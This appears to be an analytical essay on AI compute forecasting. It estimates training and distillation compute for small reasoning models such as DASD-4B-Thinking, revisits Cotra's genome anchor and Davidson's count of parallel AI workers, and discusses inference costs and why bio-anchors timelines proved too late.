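Small reasoning models learn partly from traces, which are solutions written by larger models. Xu and colleagues used several strong teachers for VibeThinker-3B without naming them, so its full training compute can't be calculated. DASD-4B-Thinking is a better example because its teacher, gpt-oss-120b, has a published training time.

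OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model, the teacher, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16-bit precision or 6 × 10²⁴ at 8-bit, or somewhere in between if it mixed the two.

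Yan and colleagues kept 448,000 traces and discarded any longer than about 64,000 tokens. The teacher uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so even if every trace had been that long, generating them would have taken 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The student then trained on most of the traces six times. The student's pretraining is the least certain entry in the table. It is based on an assumed range of 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, where the lower figure is the number used for Qwen2.5.

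| Part of the total | Parameter arithmetic or chip time (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter student | 4 to 9 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 3 to 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the traces the student learned from | at most 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Fine-tuning the student on the traces | at most 4 × 10²¹ |
| Total | 3 to 7 × 10²⁴ |

The teacher accounts for roughly 80 to 90% of the total. Distillation, which consists of writing the traces and training the student on them, adds about 1% to the student's pretraining compute. Yan and colleagues sampled several candidates for each question and discarded some, but even if they had kept only one in ten, writing all the candidates would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

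That 1% raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 47.4% to 83.3%. The 105,000 traces in the first stage alone brought it to 74.0%.

Larger models also contributed to the pretraining of VibeThinker-3B. Qwen Team used Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a version specialised in mathematics to write some of the training data for Qwen2.5, and used other models to filter it. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on Qwen2's 7 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the pretraining compute of the 3-billion-parameter model. So leaving out the reasoning traces would still not give the compute of a small model trained without help from larger ones.

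The estimate could also include failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* counts only the final training run. It notes that GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably took more. Qwen Team trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens to choose their training settings. A single run at the top of both ranges would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth of the 3-billion-parameter model's pretraining compute.

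Small-scale reinforcement learning uses very little compute by comparison. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, training a 4-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly took 22 hours on eight H100s, or about 175 chip-hours, not counting failed runs. The teacher's training took 12,000 times as many chip-hours. But the smaller model could already reason, so its figure excludes the compute needed to learn that skill in the first place.

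### Should the teacher count?

The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that one model had to learn the skill before another could copy it. Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed to train the first transformative model, which would have no stronger model to generate its training traces. A small model that learns from a large one shows that the skill fits into few parameters, but the large model that learned it first had well over 100 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes.

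The argument against counting the teacher's training compute is that many models share it. OpenAI trained the teacher, gpt-oss-120b, for general use and would have done so without this student. Yan and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter student on the first 105,000 traces, unchanged, and it scored 86.7% on AIME 2025. If ten students split the teacher's training compute equally, each one's share would be 3 to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as its own pretraining.

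No particular teacher seems to have been essential either. The 4-billion-parameter student reached 71.9% on AIME 2025 with 50,000 mathematics traces from gpt-oss-120b, and 71.3% with 25,000 from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. A small model could perhaps do without a teacher. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at most 8 × 10²² FLOP, far less than training a teacher. That is an extrapolation, though, and a weak model that rarely finds a right answer might learn much more slowly than they assumed.

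The genome anchor is used to forecast when an ability first appears, so the total compared with it should include the teacher's compute, at least until someone trains an equally good small model without a teacher. A company that wants one more small model can ignore most of that compute. With the teacher included, the total is several times 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the recalculated anchor. This comparison still applies only to contest mathematics and similar tasks.

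### A genome-like architecture

In the literal reading of the genome anchor, researchers design a transformative model with a genome-sized parameter count. Small reasoning models remove one reason for doubting this reading, because they show that a few billion parameters can hold a strong problem-solving procedure if the model can use them repeatedly.

They don't show that researchers have found anything like the genome's way of specifying a brain. VibeThinker-3B is an ordinary network that uses far less compute per parameter than the anchor assumes, and it has four times as many parameters. It also appeared in 2026, a year after the period Cotra allowed for designing such a model had ended.

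Cotra also doubted that such a compact model could learn from few samples per parameter. VibeThinker-3B's base model was trained on about 7,800 tokens per parameter, whereas the anchor's published median implies a little over two samples per parameter. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because tokens and year-long samples are very different. But the success of small models has so far depended on enormous amounts of data.

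Overtraining is partly a choice, so the 7,800 figure doesn't prove that small models need that much data. But it does make them poor evidence for the low training compute that the anchor predicts. A brain-scale model with a genome-sized parameter count remains as speculative as it was in 2020, and I expect researchers to reach useful AI with ordinary networks first.

### The genome as a limit on long samples

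Cotra's other interpretation uses the genome only to estimate how many long samples an ordinary large network needs. This fits how developers train small reasoning models, with trillions of single-token predictions followed by a few million scored attempts. Nine million attempts are about half a per cent of the 1.8 billion samples the anchor implies, so the genome figure would have been far more than enough for contest mathematics.

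That is modest support for the idea that the part of a skill that needs long samples can be small. It provides little evidence about the number, because the attempts lasted minutes rather than years. The genome is also a rough guide, because only part of it concerns the brain. Cotra notes that a more careful estimate would allow for this. If a tenth of the genome were relevant, the number of samples would fall about sixfold.

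This interpretation doesn't require a small model, so the low running compute of small models isn't evidence for it. If a transformative network still needed 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, even 12-minute samples would lower the training estimate only to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Learning new skills is the harder test for both interpretations. Cotra observed that GPT-3 succeeded mainly at tasks that take a person less than a minute and require no new learning. Small models have since succeeded at tasks that take a person much longer, but they still solve contest problems with methods they learned in training. Her video-game example would be a more informative test, and the model she assumed for it is close to the contest solver in size and running compute. Researchers could give such a model an unfamiliar game, let it play for an hour without changing its parameters, and compare its progress with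 a person's.

Even a good result would cover only an hour of learning. If each episode lasted a year, the compute used to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model would be enough for about 40,000 attempts, excluding the compute for attention, while the anchor assumes 1.8 billion attempts.

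## What changes for the number of AI workers and the forecast dates?

The chips that train a model can later run many copies of it, but long reasoning reduces how many. Tom Davidson calculated 424,000 parallel tasks in one example. The same calculation gives about 76,000 at the running example's pace of 56 tokens a second. Reasoning probably also brings the first transformative model forward by a year or two. That is a small change compared with the error in Cotra's original forecast, which now seems to be about twenty years.

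### Davidson's count of parallel tasks

Davidson extended Cotra's method in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. The answer depends on the number of copies of the AI as well as on their abilities, because a single copy, however capable, can't replace a million people.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* explains the counting method, which uses estimates of the training compute, the compute for one forward pass and the length of the training run to calculate how many forward passes per second the training chips could do afterwards.

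In one worked example, training takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson assumes 1.5 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass and 20 tokens of data per parameter. Adjusting the parameters triples the compute, and a further factor of 1.5 allows for longer horizons. For a model with p parameters:

3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 × p² = 3 × 10²⁵

This makes p about 4.7 × 10¹¹, so a forward pass takes 7.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, which means the chips perform 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s:

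3 × 10¹⁸ / (7.1 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 million tokens a second

Davidson divides this by 10 tokens a second per task. The last column of the table uses 56 instead.

| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens per second | Tasks at 10 tokens a second | Tasks at 56 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 million | 424,000 | 76,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹² | 42 million | 4.2 million | 760,000 |
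| 3 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 420 million | 42 million | 7.6 million |
| 3 × 10³³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 42 billion | 4.2 billion | 760 million |

A training run 100 times larger supports only ten times as many tasks, because the model it produces is also ten times larger. The last row has the same training compute as the genome anchor's median, but it is for an ordinary network with millions of times more parameters.

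For the genome anchor itself, Cotra's formula gives a different count. Training compute is F × H × samples, and each copy running at human speed uses F every second, so F cancels:

Copies = H × samples / training time

Training on 1.8 billion samples of 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds each over the same four months gives about 30 billion copies. Using 12-minute samples gives about 130,000. Reasoning at length therefore doesn't reduce the number of copies if the model also reasoned at length in training, because the training run then needed more chips. It does reduce the number when the model uses more compute per subjective second at work than in training.

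The speed at which each copy writes doesn't affect how many problems the chips finish in total. A copy takes 67 minutes to write 40,000 tokens at 10 tokens a second, and 12 minutes at 56 tokens a second. Either way, the chips in the first row finish about 106 problems a second. They finish fewer when the model writes more for each problem. If 1,000 tokens were enough, the same chips would finish 4,240 problems a second.

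Whether longer answers are worth the extra compute depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose a model on these chips improved as much as VibeThinker-1.5B did on AIME 2024, from 6.7% to 80.3%, while its answers grew from 1,000 to 40,000 tokens. Correct solutions would fall from about 280 a second to 85, but nearly all of the 280 would be to the easiest problems, so someone with a hard problem would prefer fewer, better workers.

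### How many copies can real chips run?

Davidson's calculation ignores attention and memory traffic. For the 3-billion-parameter model, these affect the number of copies more than the pace does. Chips performing 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could run 4.5 million copies at 56 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. If 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s were also the chips' rated maximum, reading the cache would reduce the number to about 245,000.

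Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model. The estimate combines a theoretical model of the chips with 111 measured runs, which showed that real systems reach about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The figures in the table are Epoch AI's totals divided by 56 tokens a second.

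| Text the model reads before writing 1,000 tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Copies at 56 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 360 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 110 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 9 million |

Sixteen times as much text cuts the number of copies 40-fold. The drop is probably steeper than it would be for one long chain of reasoning, because in these requests the model must reprocess the whole text for every 1,000 tokens it writes. But agents on large projects read a lot, so the bottom row may be closer to their case than the top one.

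*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Using the most capable current models, agents running nonstop would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, so this is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of 11 to 57, more than the 5.6-fold difference between 10 and 56 tokens a second.

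These estimates cover far more chips than any one company used for training. A comment on *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, argues that the wider supply is the one to count, because companies with models this valuable would outbid everyone else for rented chips and run the models on those too. Davidson's count is best read as the number of AI workers available on the first day.

### The Navier–Stokes run

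Some problems take so many tokens that the number of problems matters more than the number of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presented a proof, produced by an unreleased model, that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, and its researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another.

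Willison's (2026) commentary, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's figures. The agents reached their solution after 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Converting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. Across all the problems OpenAI attempted in the same effort, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million using the public rates for GPT-6 Astra.

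At those rates, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, more than six times the prize for solving it. If all 10,000 agents worked on the problem throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, slightly slower than in the running example, and cost about $7 an hour, which is quite cheap for a mathematician. The total is high because it covers 880,000 hours of such work on one problem. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model truly costs to run, and the estimate leaves out the text that the agents read.

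But the run probably used much less compute than training. If the model were the size of the one in Davidson's example, writing 130 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, not counting attention, or 0.3% of the 3 × 10²⁵ used for training. The training chips could do it in less than nine hours. A developer can therefore run inference on this scale for a few important problems long before it has enough compute to do so for ordinary work. Even the 33 million to 167 million agents that Li and Bye expect could handle only about 3,300 to 16,700 such problems at once.

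### Falling prices

AI workers that are expensive today may soon be cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents.

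If the price of a Navier–Stokes proof fell at that rate, $6.5 million would become $500,000 after a year and about $38,000 after two. But this extrapolates from a trend measured on short questions to a research problem that took thousands of agents. The rate also slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up.

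How fast prices fall also depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. It attributes about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition, which can lower prices without making the models more efficient. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies also sell at a loss.

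Demand could slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while its rough measures of demand grow about tenfold. If that continues, the price of the best models could rise even as existing abilities get cheaper. Supply may be growing faster for agents than for other uses. Jason Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

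Davidson expected running costs to matter little. In the Open Philanthropy report's simulations, runtime compute rarely limits automation. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that a chip rented for $1 an hour performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so a brain-like 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost $10 an hour. It adds in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, and that the price would fall later. The Navier–Stokes run is closer to the case in the footnote than to the $10 estimate.

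### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

Cotra's report put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Davidson used the same estimates of training compute but, among other changes, accounted for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2043. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviews both forecasts, drawing on John Crox's comparison with real data.

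In the two forecasts, effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) grew 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because computation grew 3.6-fold and efficiency threefold. Cotra had expected efficiency to grow only about 30% a year, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

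Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a model that nobody has built. Alexander replies that AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then, and that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

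A rough calculation with the genome anchor shows how much the growth rate matters. Getting from 10²³ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2020, to the anchor's median of 3 × 10³³ takes 19 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 10 years at 10.7-fold. This calculation ignores the spending limits that Cotra built into her forecast. With the small model's inputs, the anchor falls to 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the same calculation would have predicted transformative AI for 2021.

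Alexander leaves inference compute out of the factors he multiplies together, but he does mention its effect, a bend in the trend around 2024, when models began to reason at length and the length of tasks they could complete began to grow faster. Cotra's model didn't measure this, and Alexander thinks the effect was probably too small to explain much of the error.

The size of the gain supports him. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, reasoning was worth about as much as ten times the training compute. If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that gain brings the forecast date forward by one year. At Cotra's 3.6-fold, it brings the date forward by not quite two. But this calculation assumes that reasoning gives a one-time gain. If developers keep finding ways to make longer reasoning useful, the gain will grow, and forecasts that leave out inference will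 give dates that are too late by a growing margin.

Alexander's use of METR's time horizons is less convincing. He cites models' ability to do tasks lasting hours as evidence against Cotra's short-horizon anchor, but METR's results concern finished models, not how developers trained them. He adds that the choice of anchor barely affects the date, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

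### Three ways to count reasoning in a forecast

A forecaster can treat reasoning as algorithmic progress. Davidson's framework treats every software improvement this way, counting one FLOP with better algorithms as several FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A tenfold gain from reasoning then cuts the training requirement to a tenth. This method is simple, but it leaves out the extra tokens that produced the gain.

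The forecaster could instead keep training and inference compute separate and trade one for the other. At an exchange rate of 15, a developer can cut training compute to a tenth by using 15 times as much inference compute on each task. Davidson's model includes a version of this trade, in which developers can use enormous amounts of runtime compute to automate work sooner.

Forecasters can also treat reasoning only as a limit on deployment. The training requirement and the date of the first capable model then stay the same, but each copy needs more compute, so fewer copies can run.

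The table compares the three, assuming a tenfold reduction in training compute, 15 times as much inference compute and 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute. The last column shows how many copies the training chips could run, relative to a forecast without reasoning.

| How reasoning enters | Training compute | First capable model | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1/10 | 1 year earlier | 1/10 |
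| Trade between training and inference | 1/10 | 1 year earlier | 1/150 |
| Limit on deployment | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1/15 |

If the gain from reasoning depends on longer answers, treating it as algorithmic progress overestimates the number of copies by a factor of 15. When extra inference makes up for less training, the first capable workers arrive early, but there are very few of them. This scarcity may not last long, because about a year later the developer could afford the full training run, and the resulting model would not need the extra inference.

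If reasoning only limits deployment, a 15-fold shortage of copies takes about two years to make up at Epoch AI's rate of supply growth, or one year if costs fall 13-fold. Reasoning brings forward the first capable model by about the same amount of time, so a forecast of widespread automation that includes only one of these effects could be a year or two too early or too late.

A forecaster can easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a task would take 10³⁰ FLOP of training without reasoning. The forecaster lowers this to 10²⁹ because reasoning cuts the training needed by a factor of ten, then to 10²⁸ because developers can replace another factor of ten with inference. But the first factor comes from comparing models that reason at length with models that don't, so it already includes the gain from extra inference.

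Part of the gain may still be separate, because training a model to reason can make each token more useful. If a reasoning model writes m times as many tokens and the exchange rate is r, the gain divides as follows:

log₁₀(total gain) = log₁₀(better use of each token) + log m / log r

If the total gain is 10 and r is 15, the extra tokens explain the whole gain for a model that writes 15 times as much. If the model writes only four times as much, the extra tokens explain about a threefold gain, and training it to use tokens better explains another threefold gain. Only the gain from better training counts as algorithmic progress. The figures come from different benchmarks, so this split is only an illustration, but a forecaster who wants to use both methods needs a calculation like it.

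Falling prices partly reflect better algorithms and smaller models, so a forecast that already includes algorithmic progress can't count the whole 13-fold price drop as a separate improvement.

### Current forecasts

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. With computation growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 22-fold, and the rough calculation for the genome anchor would give eight years from 2020 instead of ten. If such an estimate includes reasoning models' scores, it already contains some of the gain from inference, and adding another factor of ten for reasoning would count that part twice.

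Expected dates have moved a long way since 2020. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect the present approach to AI to fail. Crox's recalculated date of 2030 is near the early end of that range, and Davidson's 2043 is towards the late end.

Alexander also says the AI Futures Project guesses that AI will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own improvement. Models were approaching a time horizon of one day when he wrote, though he warns that the project's figure might be quite different on METR's scale.

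In 2022, Cotra also moved her own median earlier than her report's, to about 2040, and Alexander expects that it is even earlier now.
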